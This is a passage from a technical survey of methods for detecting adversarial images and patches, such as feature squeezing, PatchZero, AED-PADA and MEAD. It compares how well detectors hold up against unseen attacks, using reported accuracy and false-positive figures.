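| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L₂, ε = 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
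| *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* | CIFAR-10, L₂, ε = 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet, L₂, ε = 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

The two exceptions implied 66% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet, where the best classifiers had reached 79% and 55%.

The 56% figure comes from a false positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error rate of 5%. Those tests used attacks aimed at the detector, but the attacks were probably too weak. This is especially clear on MNIST, where the same detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks with an L₂ size of up to 8.9. That is much more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often turn a 4 into a genuine 9, and a detector can't reject genuine 9s without raising false alarms.

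Most of the 14 detectors were tested on only a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. That is fair to authors who claimed general robustness, but less fair to those who claimed only to detect the attacks they tested, because that narrower claim can be true without implying anything about a classifier. Tramèr reports that later re-evaluations completely broke many of the published detectors.

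The check also casts doubt on RADAR, which missed at most 6% of attacks at a limit of 16 levels, with 5% false positives. Unless the CIFAR-10 classifiers it protected mislabelled over 15% of clean images, these results would imply a classifier better than any on today's main leaderboard.

### How far robust classifiers have come since

That leaderboard is RobustBench, which ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by robust accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 8 levels. The top accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points, from 66.56% among entries from before mid-2022 to 73.71% in April 2026. Tramèr's figure of 79% is for changes half as large, so it can't be compared directly with either number. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 75.28% for another model, but RobustBench lists 73.10% for that model after a stronger attack.

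Some of the 2022 claims still exceed the accuracy of any classifier on the leaderboard. Two of the CIFAR-10 detectors had implied robust accuracies of at least 81% at 10 levels and 80% at 13 levels, which the best classifier doesn't reach even at 8 levels, where the task is easier. However, *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally excludes defences that run an optimisation loop on each input, so the leaderboard wouldn't usually include a slow classifier like the one in the proof.

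Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top entry, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This supports the view that robustness needs data, although generated images are themselves a product of computation. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. People also score only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack changes some of them so much that the original label no longer fits.

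### Certified detectors and classifiers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee for each image it counts as robust, so a weak attack can't inflate its robust accuracy. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified detector at twice the distance. The classifier's robust accuracy was 39% at 4 levels, and the detector's was 37% at 8 levels. The classifier's was 33% at 8 levels, and the detector's was 32% at 16.

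This is close to what the theorem predicts, but it isn't a strict test of the theorem, because unlimited computation could certify more images than practical methods do. A slow certified classifier with a higher score would therefore not be surprising. Still, the match suggests that the factor of two is a good guide to what current methods achieve.

### What the theorem covers

Robust risk depends on the worst image within ε of each clean one. A 99% detection rate on FGSM covers only one altered image per original, so it neither implies a robust classifier nor contradicts the theorem. In the earlier example with 100 measurements, an attacker free to choose the direction would shift inputs the opposite way from the known attack, and the discriminator would catch almost none of them.

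An unseen attack falls between these two cases. An attack chosen without regard to the detector may produce images that the detector flags, even when nearby images would evade it. The theorem therefore doesn't directly limit how well detection transfers from one such attack to another. But a system with 90% robust accuracy at ε would handle at least 90% of images correctly under every attack within that limit, seen or unseen.

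*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports results under detector-aware attacks. For L∞ changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 38.8% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%. It caught only 2.7% from an L₂ attack with a limit of 3.0, which allows every change that the L∞ limit does and many larger ones. These rates are much lower than the 99% figures for fixed attacks, but they are easier to believe. Adding up the errors as Tramèr does gives a robust accuracy of about 30% for the L∞ attack, far below what classifiers already achieve at 4 levels.

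The theorem also assumes that the system is fixed before the test images arrive. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied learners that can use the unlabelled test images, attacked or not, to build the model. They proved that a reject option can triple the size of the change that such a learner withstands, though their method may fail to find a suitable model.

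Gluch and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to their own setting either. Their attackers may submit any input, not just a slightly altered clean one.

The proof also doesn't apply to patches if their size is the number of adjoining pixels they cover, because that measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Two patches in opposite corners can each be small, but a single patch covering both would have to span most of the image.

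## Detecting adversarial patches

A patch can change the pixels in its small region by any amount, and a printed patch has to work at different distances, angles and positions. Patches therefore tend to be conspicuous, but the evidence is confined to one part of the image. A detector that averages its output over all positions, as the Bosch detector did, would dilute that evidence with output from clean areas.

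*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes two local signs of a patch that other detectors use. Patches tend to have high entropy, meaning their pixel values are hard to predict, and they produce a dense cluster of strong responses in the classifier's first layer. Detectors usually look for regions above a fixed cut-off, which an attacker can learn to stay below. SpaNN instead marks the strong responses at a series of cut-offs and records how the number and spread of the clusters change as the cut-off rises. A small trained network turns these changes into a score. SpaNN was at least 96.6% accurate when protecting image classifiers and 86.1% when protecting models that locate objects, however many patches the image contained.

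### Training on what a denoiser removes

An earlier method isolates the patch's texture before the discriminator sees it. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, denoise each image x and subtract the result from the original:

R(x) = x − g(x; σ)

The denoiser g breaks the image into small wave-like patterns (wavelets) at different positions and scales, shrinks the weak ones, which are mostly noise, and puts the image back together. The setting σ controls how much it removes. The residual R(x) contains little of the smooth background but some of the sharp edges and much of the patch's texture. Averaged over 200 CIFAR-10 images, the residuals of clean images were strongest near the centre, where the objects' edges are, while those of attacked images were strongest inside the patch.

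The discriminator was a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. Its attack examples were rectangles with sides of 4 to 8 pixels, altered by PGD within a limit of 8 or 16 brightness levels. Arvinte and colleagues kept only the patches that fooled the classifier. The clean set included copies with random noise of up to 3 levels, which discourages the discriminator from treating all noise as an attack.

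The table compares the discriminator with LID, an older detector that measures how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Both were trained on the same attacks.

| Limit on change within the patch | Attacks that fooled the classifier | AUC, residual detector | False positive rate at 95% detection, residual detector | Same, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels (in training) | 16% | 0.934 | 25.8% | 53.7% |
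| 16 levels (in training) | 26% | 0.982 | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 64 levels (used to choose σ) | 63% | 0.9995 | 0.03% | 87.0% |
| None | 82% | 0.9999 | 0.00% | 88.7% |

The residual detector did better on strong patches than on the ones it trained on, while LID did worse. But all four attacks are versions of PGD, so the table shows transfer to larger changes, not to a new kind of patch. Gong and colleagues' FGSM detector also caught changes larger than those it trained on.

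Very small patches leave little residual, so Arvinte and colleagues added a second rule that flags any image whose top two classifier scores are too close. The discriminator alone caught 60% of successful single-pixel attacks, and with the second rule only 2 of 300 went undetected.

The system is much weaker than the averages in the table suggest when the attacker can choose the patch's position. It caught an unrestricted patch in every possible position for only 8% of images. With several hundred positions, a miss rate below 1% per position is enough to produce that result. A stricter second rule protected about half the images but raised the false positive rate to 17%. Attackers who knew about the detector made smoother patches and succeeded on 73% to 88% of images when they could choose the best of 40 positions.

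Residuals can also help detect faint changes over a whole image. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, trained a detector with two streams. One takes the colour image, and the other takes residuals from three fixed filters that compare each pixel with a prediction from its neighbours. The filters come from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. After training on PGD alone, the detector caught 94% to 100% of images from five attacks on ten ImageNet classes, though they don't give the matching false positive rate. The residuals mattered most for BIM, where the residual stream alone caught 91% of images, compared with 53% for the colour stream alone.

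A detector trained on BIM caught only 64% to 70% of the images from each of the five attacks, so it had not learned to detect even BIM well. None of the five was a patch attack, so these results don't show whether the second stream would help detect patches.

### Finding the patch and painting over it

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) locates adversarial patches and paints over them, rather than only flagging the image. A trained network estimates which pixels belong to a patch and marks them. The system enlarges the marked area slightly to catch the patch's edges and fills it with the dataset's average colour. The classifier then labels the repainted image.

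Xu and colleagues trained versions of the network on three attacks, each confined to a rectangle covering 2% of an ImageNet image. AutoPGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The figures are the classifier's accuracy after repainting, not detection rates. The classifier was 81.6% accurate on clean images.

| Trained on | PGD patches | AutoPGD patches | Carlini–Wagner patches |
|---|---|---|---|
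| No defence | 14.4% | 9.4% | 49.6% |
| PGD | 81.1% | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| AutoPGD | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 80.7% | 80.7% | 77.4% |
| Perfect marking of the patch | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.4% |

Networks trained on one of the two PGD attacks worked almost as well on the other. On Carlini–Wagner patches, networks trained on other attacks recovered only about 55% to 70% of the accuracy that perfect marking would have restored, while the network trained on Carlini–Wagner recovered 88%. The Carlini–Wagner attack did the least damage to the undefended classifier, but it was the hardest to remove and the best to train on. Xu and colleagues suggest that its patches are subtler, and that a network able to find subtle patches can also find obvious ones.

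Deciding pixel by pixel also helped with unfamiliar shapes. A version trained only on square patches protected an object-detection model against diamonds, octagons and rectangles. The attacks cut the model's score from 27.3% on clean images to zero, and repainting raised it to 20.7%.

Like FaceGuard, PatchZero repairs images instead of rejecting them, which makes false alarms less harmful. It lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images by less than 0.2 percentage points. Failures occurred when a patch resembled the background, when part of its border was not repainted, or when it covered the object itself. Attacks that also targeted the marking network did more damage. Even after PatchZero was trained against them, its accuracy on PGD patches was only 55%.

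### Training on one patch and testing on nine others

Accuracy on a known patch can be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *The Unseen Adversaries* with ten patches on 2,000 pictures from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained on 60% of the pictures and tested on the rest.

The detectors have two parts. An existing network turns the image into a list of features, and a simple classifier trained on clean images and one patch predicts whether the image contains a patch. The feature networks were VGG16, which is convolutional, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into tiles and can relate any tile to any other. The simple classifiers included AdaBoost, random forests, logistic regression and SGD, which is named after the stochastic gradient descent used to train it. Logistic regression and SGD are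 linear, meaning they add up weighted features.

When tested on the patch used in training, VGG with AdaBoost averaged 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. Most other results on the training patch were between 93% and 100%, although ViT with AdaBoost fell as low as 86%. The next table shows the SGD results on ImageNet. Each unseen figure is the average over the nine patches left out of training.

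| Patch used in training | VGG, seen | VGG, unseen | ViT, seen | ViT, unseen | ViT, unseen with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
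| 7 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Kumar and Agarwal give no false positive rates, but limits on them can be calculated from the accuracies, as in the Bosch tests. If every test used the same clean images and an equal number of patched ones, the ViT detectors caught on average only 54% to 61% of unseen patches, with a false positive rate of at most 7%. The VGG detectors caught on average 39% to 43%, with a false positive rate of at most 4%. Both types of detector caught at least 93% of the patches they were trained on.

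On unseen patches, accuracy fell more with VGG features than with ViT features, and more with AdaBoost and random forests than with the linear classifiers. Logistic regression came second to SGD, averaging about 64% with VGG and 72% with ViT on unseen ImageNet patches. Choosing a detector by its accuracy on the known patch would favor VGG with AdaBoost, which generalizes poorly to new patches. AdaBoost and random forests decide by testing single features, so they may rely too heavily on the few that best identify the training patch, whereas a linear classifier can spread its weight over many features.

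The choice of training patch matters too, but no patch was best for both networks. Patch 3 was the worst to train on with VGG and one of the best with ViT. With ViT, patches that were slightly harder to learn tended to transfer better. The correlation between accuracy on seen and unseen patches was about −0.7 on both datasets, although ten patches are too few to confirm the trend. This resembles the PatchZero result, in which the attack that was hardest to remove was the best to train on.

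Kumar and Agarwal then added three kinds of noise to the clean and patched test images, without retraining the detectors. On seen patches, VGG with SGD lost 2 to 3 percentage points. On unseen patches, ViT with SGD lost about 6 points, leaving averages of 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet. Noise also made the attack more effective, raising the share of patched images that a ResNet-18 classifier gave the attacker's chosen label from 46% to between 77% and 78%.

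Common ways of varying the training images made little difference to accuracy on unseen patches. Random transformations, blanked-out squares and strong colour changes gave 83% to 86% accuracy, compared with 85% without them.

Ojaswee and Agarwal, in *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*, had earlier fine-tuned whole networks on the same ten patches. One of them, NASNetMobile, did only 3% worse on unseen patches than on seen ones, mainly because it was already at least 17% worse than the other networks on seen ones. Fine-tuning sometimes does better, though. In the 2026 comparison, a fine-tuned MobileNet-V2 beat ViT with SGD on unseen ImageNet patches, although its accuracy varied more.

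### Patches of a different kind

The ten patches come from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) and were all made with the same procedure. Each is a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, designed to fool the same three classifiers. The patches differ only in their target label, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar", and in the resulting pattern. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from a fairly mild change in the attack.

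*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on more varied patches. The patches hide people from models that locate objects, and some look like natural pictures, such as a dog. One of the defences, *Segment and Complete* (2021), marks and removes patches much as PatchZero does, and its developers reported that it worked well on unseen attacks. The area it marked overlapped the true patch by 21% to 32% on three ordinary kinds of patch, but by about 1% or less on two natural-looking kinds.

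These misses did less harm than one might expect from the numbers, because the natural-looking patches were weaker attacks. Without a defence, the models' average precision at finding people was 71 to 73 out of 100 with natural-looking patches and 34 to 44 with ordinary ones.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between ordinary and natural-looking patches, although researchers had often explained such failures by natural-looking patches having less of it. The ordinary patches resembled one another, while the natural-looking ones were further from them by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. On this account, the defences failed because they had learned what ordinary patches look like.

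Results from retraining on more varied patches support that explanation. Zheng and colleagues built a dataset with 94 types of patch and left two attacks out of the training set. On those two, retraining raised average precision with *Segment and Complete* from 4 to 71 and from 34 to 64. Another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved much less, from 18 to 22 and from 8 to 38, so varied training data doesn't guarantee a good defence against unseen attacks.

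A detector trained on one adversarial patch can miss other kinds of patch. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of a robot-control model, using one optimised patch. It flagged every image with that patch or a patch of random noise, but only 5.7% of images with a plain white patch and 2.2% of those with a plain black one. Its false positive rate was 1.5%, so it barely distinguished plain patches from no patch.

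Ignoring a harmless white square would be an advantage, but an effective patch doesn't have to look like noise. Horiba and colleagues also inserted an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot gripper during ten short intervals of each task. This reduced the robot's success rate from 54% to 4%, while the optimised patch reduced it to 26%. They trained a separate detector for the gripper picture, and it caught the picture every time but had a false positive rate of 9.5%. They did not test the first detector on this picture.

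## Choosing which known attacks to train on

In the patch tests, the best patch to train on differed between feature networks. The best choice is just as uncertain for whole-image attacks, and there are dozens of published ones to choose from. One network can learn to detect several attacks at once, as Gong and colleagues showed with FGSM and JSMA. But each added attack takes more computing time, and one that resembles the others adds little. The goal is therefore to choose a few attacks that prepare the detector for the rest.

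### One training attack at a time

*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate version of the same detector on each of 11 attack settings and tested every version on all 11. The detector reduces the feature maps from each of five inner layers of the protected classifier to a list of numbers. It then treats the five lists as the words of a sentence and passes them to a small network of a type designed to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The sequence captures how an adversarial change grows from layer to layer.

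The table gives AUC on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images of 100 kinds of object, with a ResNet-34 classifier. EAD is a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, two of them versions of AutoPGD. The averages include the attack used in training.

| Trained on | DeepFool | EAD | PGD, 8 levels | AutoAttack, 8 levels | Average over all 11 |
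|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 levels | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| EAD | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| PGD, 5 levels | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| PGD, 8 levels | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

DeepFool was the best attack to train on for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have ten classes each, with average AUCs of 0.99, but it was the worst for CIFAR-100. There, the detector trained on DeepFool had an AUC of only 0.35 on AutoAttack, meaning it usually rated AutoAttack images as cleaner than clean ones. This was even lower than the AUC of the detector trained on EAD, the only one Wang and colleagues mention as falling below 0.5 on AutoAttack. The size of the changes to the images can't explain the DeepFool detector's failure, because it scored 0.92 on PGD images with the same limit on those changes.

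The safest attack to train on was not the same for every classifier. In this table it appears to be PGD with the smaller limit, but with Inception-V3 on CIFAR-100, the detector trained on that attack scored only 0.57 on AutoAttack, and PGD with a limit of 8 levels gave the best average, 0.90. Wang and colleagues recommend combining a detector trained on DeepFool with one trained on PGD. They don't report results for the combination, and the two detectors' false alarms together would have to stay within one limit.

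In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) instead kept the training attack fixed and varied the detector. They trained every detector on FGSM, the quickest attack to run, with the change to each pixel limited to about 8 levels.

Their own detector, the transport detector, treats a residual network as moving each image through space, one step per block of layers. It records each step's length and one measure of its direction, and a random forest uses these values to classify the image as clean or adversarial. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's inner-layer activity is from what is typical of each class. A third detector uses natural scene statistics, which are regularities in the pixel values of ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

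| Tested on | Transport, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM | Scene statistics, trained on FGSM | Scene statistics, trained on the tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 96.0% | 77.2% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| AutoPGD | 89.3% | 77.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| AutoAttack | 85.1% | 72.1% | 51.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFool | 91.0% | 80.1% | 51.4% | 99.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.2% | 79.9% | 50.8% | 93.9% |

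The scene-statistics detector trained on FGSM transferred only to BIM and AutoPGD, which repeat the FGSM step. It was no better than guessing on DeepFool. The same statistics separate DeepFool images from clean ones almost perfectly (last column), but the detector did not learn to use that difference from FGSM images.

The transport detector beat the Mahalanobis detector by up to 19 percentage points, with BIM on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gap was under 3 points for six of the seven unseen attacks. The transport detector's false positive rate stayed below 10%.

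Karkar and colleagues also retrained the protected classifier to transform clean images as little as possible while still classifying them correctly. This generally made an attack easier to detect if the detector had trained on it, but it helped less with unseen attacks and sometimes made them harder to detect. They suspect that the retraining makes the features of the training attack less varied, so the detector learns a narrower pattern.

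### Selecting several attacks

*AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-step method for choosing the training attacks. It starts with ten known attacks, all limited to changes of 2 brightness levels, and picks a few that together cover as much as possible of the space the ten occupy.

The first is to learn features that separate the attacks. A network turns each attacked image i into a vector zᵢ, and contrastive training pulls together vectors from the same attack and pushes apart those from different ones. For each image it minimises

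Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

where p runs over P(i), the other images in the batch from the same attack, a runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. What the images depict, and what the classifier made of them, plays no part.

The second step clusters the attacks by similarity. The similarity between two attacks is the inverse of their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The method chooses the number of clusters, with a minimum of three, using a standard score for how compact and well separated the clusters are.

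In the third step, the method takes one attack from each group. It tries every combination and keeps the one with the highest coverage score:

coverage = (sum of the spreads of the chosen attacks) / (distance between the chosen attacks together and all ten together)

For a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the attacks formed three groups: FGSM, PGD and three FGSM variants; BIM and two attacks on inner layers; and Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. The rule selected BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DIM, an iterative variant of FGSM that randomly transforms the image. BIM and PGD are almost the same algorithm, yet they were in different groups for ResNet-18 and in the same group for VGG-16, so the groups depend on the network as well as on how the attacks work.

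The last step trains the detector by domain adaptation, a technique for carrying what a model has learned from labelled source data over to different target data. Ordinarily it needs unlabelled examples from the target, which here would be images from the unseen attack. AED-PADA uses none. Its stand-in for the target is a set of 5,000 clean images and 5,000 attacked ones, 500 from each of the ten known attacks. Each chosen attack supplies another 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images with labels, and has its own branch of the network. Training minimises

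L = classification error + λ · mismatch + γ · disagreement

The mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the features of each source and those of the stand-in. Grosse and colleagues used the same measure to compare batches. The disagreement is how much the branches' outputs differ on the stand-in. The network takes in both the image and the output of three fixed steganalysis filters, like the two-stream detector of Gao and colleagues.

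The detector is thus adapting to a wider mixture of known attacks. Whether that helps with an unseen one is a matter for experiment.

### How well the selected attacks prepared the detector

Peng and colleagues tested AED-PADA on seven newer attacks with the same limit of 2 levels. The table gives average accuracy over the seven for AED-PADA and two earlier detectors (the sentiment detector and one that uses steganalysis features). The "one attack" columns are averages over the ten possible training attacks, and the "selected" columns use the attacks AED-PADA chose.

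| Images, protected classifier | AED-PADA | Steganalysis, one attack | Steganalysis, selected | Sentiment, one attack | Sentiment, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.3% | 83.6% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 79.9% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 81.0% | 84.2% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 91.2% | 86.8% | 89.1% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
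| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.7% | 84.5% | 93.4% | 86.2% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.5% | 85.1% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 93.1% |

The selected attacks improved the steganalysis detector in all six settings, by up to 9 points, but made the sentiment detector worse in four. This may be partly because the "selected" versions had only 5,000 attacked images per attack, whereas the "one attack" versions had 20,000 or 25,000 from a single attack. Still, a set of attacks that suits one detector evidently doesn't suit all detectors.

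AED-PADA did worse in some cases than its averages suggest. On SVHN with ResNet-18, it had the same 99.73% accuracy on five of the seven attacks, or 54 errors in 20,000 images. It most likely caught every attacked image and wrongly flagged 54 of the 10,000 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.5%. At the same threshold, its 74.5% accuracy on AutoPGD would mean that it caught only about 49% of the attacked images. The other detectors did no better on AutoPGD, so the problem may be the images themselves, perhaps because the attack barely changed many of them.

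Most of the seven test attacks are also close relatives of the training attacks. Three are variants of FGSM, one is a version of PGD, and another extends one of the inner-layer attacks. An attack on image frequencies was the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, with 84% accuracy for the ResNet-18 classifier and 66% for VGG-16. None of the test attacks used a patch or a different norm.

AED-PADA worked well on changes both larger and smaller than those it was trained on, whereas Gong and colleagues' FGSM detector had missed smaller ones. After training on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of 2 levels, AED-PADA was 89.9% accurate on changes of 1 level, the smallest possible in an 8-bit image, and at least 95% accurate on changes of 4 and 8 levels.

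The detector also remained accurate when the protected classifier changed. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on attacks against ResNet-18 was 89.3% accurate on attacks against VGG-16, and 91.6% the other way round. Changing the dataset reduced accuracy more. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN was 83.0% accurate, and 85.1% in the other direction, about 10 points below the results without a change of dataset. LID, the next-best detector in these two tests, scored 71.6% and 80.2%.

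### How much the selection rule contributes

Peng and colleagues tested the selection rule by comparing sets of attacks from different groups with sets from a single group. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the eight mixed sets averaged 93.9% and the three single-group sets averaged 92.2%. With VGG-16, the averages were 87.8% and 87.5%. These gains are much smaller than AED-PADA's lead over the other detectors, so most of that lead must come from other parts of the design.

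The eight sets from different groups were also only some of the 30 possible with ResNet-18, and how the researchers chose them could affect the average. Ranking the eight by coverage score did put the most accurate set first, but four of them were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy, although their coverage scores ranged from 59 to 81. Ordinary changes to the training settings changed accuracy by up to 0.5 points. Some swaps had a larger effect, such as replacing Carlini–Wagner with DeepFool, from the same group, which lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in an otherwise identical set.

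Training on more attacks didn't improve accuracy steadily. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 91.9% with two attacks to 94.7% with three and 95.0% with seven. On SVHN, it fell from 94.3% with three attacks to 91.3% with four, then rose to 95.0% with six.

Halving the weights λ and γ reduced performance by only 0.2 points, but the published tests don't include a version with both set to zero, which would show what the adaptation step contributes. They also don't include the same network trained in the ordinary way on all ten attacks, so it's hard to tell whether careful selection works better than using all of them.

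### Updating from a few examples

However well the builder chooses, some attack will eventually get through. The defenders may then have only a handful of examples of it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *MetaAdvDet*, train a detector specifically to learn from so few:

1. Draw 30 small tasks, each with clean images and images from one known attack.
2. For each task, copy the main network and train the copy for 12 steps on one or a few images of each kind.
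3. Test the copy on other images from the same task, and work out which change to the weights would reduce its errors.
4. Add up these changes over the 30 tasks and apply them to the main network.

This repeats over many batches of tasks. Afterwards, the main network needs only a few steps of training to learn to detect an attack. When a new attack appears, the defenders fine-tune the network for 20 steps on the examples they have.

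Ma and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for identifying clean images. In tasks with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that never flags anything scores 0.67. The table gives results on attacks from families left out of training.

| Images | One example, MetaAdvDet | Five examples, MetaAdvDet | Five examples, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
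| Fashion-MNIST | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector with one example was barely better than no detector. Five examples helped more for some attacks than others. The score reached 0.92 for an attack that leaves conspicuous traces by warping the image, and 0.74 for NewtonFool, which changes pixel values.

Average performance on unseen attacks shows how well a detector works before anyone has responded to an attack. MetaAdvDet also measures how fast a detector can recover. The two measures can rank detectors differently, since a detector that starts badly may learn quickly.

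Recent work on updating detectors mostly addresses related problems. *Fleet* (2026) updates a detector of AI-generated images five times, each time using a few samples from a new image generator. Accuracy on the original validation data fell only from 99.98% to 99.78%, and accuracy on images from one earlier generator rose from 88% to 91% over later updates. *ARISE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also updates a detector of forged media in stages, using newly labelled examples, and tests it after each stage on every attack so far.

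The simplest alternative is to retrain on all the data collected so far. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses this as its baseline and notes that it works but takes a lot of computation, because each update trains on all the earlier data again. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) deals with adversarial images, but it updates the classifier and has no separate detector. It focuses on updating quickly, since attackers can exploit a newly published attack until the update is ready.

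All these methods need someone to identify and label the new attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) avoids this by retraining a detector on its own predictions. The detector flags text prompts that try to make a language model break its rules. Without updates, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% as the prompts changed. Retraining worked well when the detector started with enough data and was updated often enough to follow a slow drift.

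Letting a detector label its own new training images looks risky for adversarial images, because a new attack can differ abruptly from earlier ones. If the sentiment detector trained on DeepFool had labelled AutoAttack images itself, it would probably have added most of them to its next training set as clean.

### Scoring a detector against several attacks at once

An average over attacks also doesn't show whether a detector misses the same images for every attack. Suppose it catches 90% of images from each of four attacks. If it always misses the same images, an attacker who tries all four gets past it on 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the detector catches all four versions of only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of images, and the attacker succeeds on 34%. The average is 90% in both cases, and so is the score on the worst single attack.

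*MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) tests a detector against several attacks on each image, all under the same norm and limit on perturbation size. It discards the versions that don't fool the classifier, and counts an image as detected only if the detector flags every remaining version.

Their attacks differ in their goals as well as their search methods. Besides the usual goal of raising the classifier's error, they use three others, one of which is to make the classifier as unsure as possible. In a two-dimensional example, attacks with the usual goal pushed points well into the wrong class, while attacks that maximized uncertainty left them near the boundary. A detector trained on the first kind was 71% accurate on it and 62% on the second. One trained on the second kind was 87% accurate on it and 63% on the first. Training on both gave 66% on the first kind and 80% on the second.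 For each kind, this was less accurate than training on that kind alone but more accurate than training only on the other.

On CIFAR-10, with changes limited by the sum of their absolute sizes, feature squeezing had an AUC of about 0.93 for three of the four goals and 0.74 for the goal of uncertainty. The average is 0.88, but the MEAD score was 0.75. Another detector, which estimates how typical an image's inner-layer activity is, scored 0.70 to 0.74 on each goal separately but only 0.51 on all of them together, so it must have missed different images for different goals.

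The best of the five detectors on CIFAR-10 used natural scene statistics, the method that failed on most unseen attacks after training on FGSM. Here it was trained on PGD, but its average MEAD score was only 0.72, and it flagged 66% of clean images when set to catch 95% of attacks. Overall, detectors trained on PGD did about as well as those trained only on clean images, so training on one attack helped little by this measure.

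MEAD scores are comparable only between tests that use the same set of attacks, since every added attack is another chance for a miss. The attacks also don't target the detector, so the scores don't measure performance against detector-aware attacks.

The same criterion can guide the design of a detector. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) combines the outputs of several trained detectors to make the worst result over a set of attacks as good as possible. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combination consistently beat the individual detectors against simultaneous attacks. This moves the choice of training attacks to a later stage, because each detector can specialise and the combination covers the gaps. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024), which develops the same idea, argues that fooling several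 overlapping detectors at once would take an attacker a lot of effort, but leaves that to future work.

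## Pretrained encoders and simple image statistics

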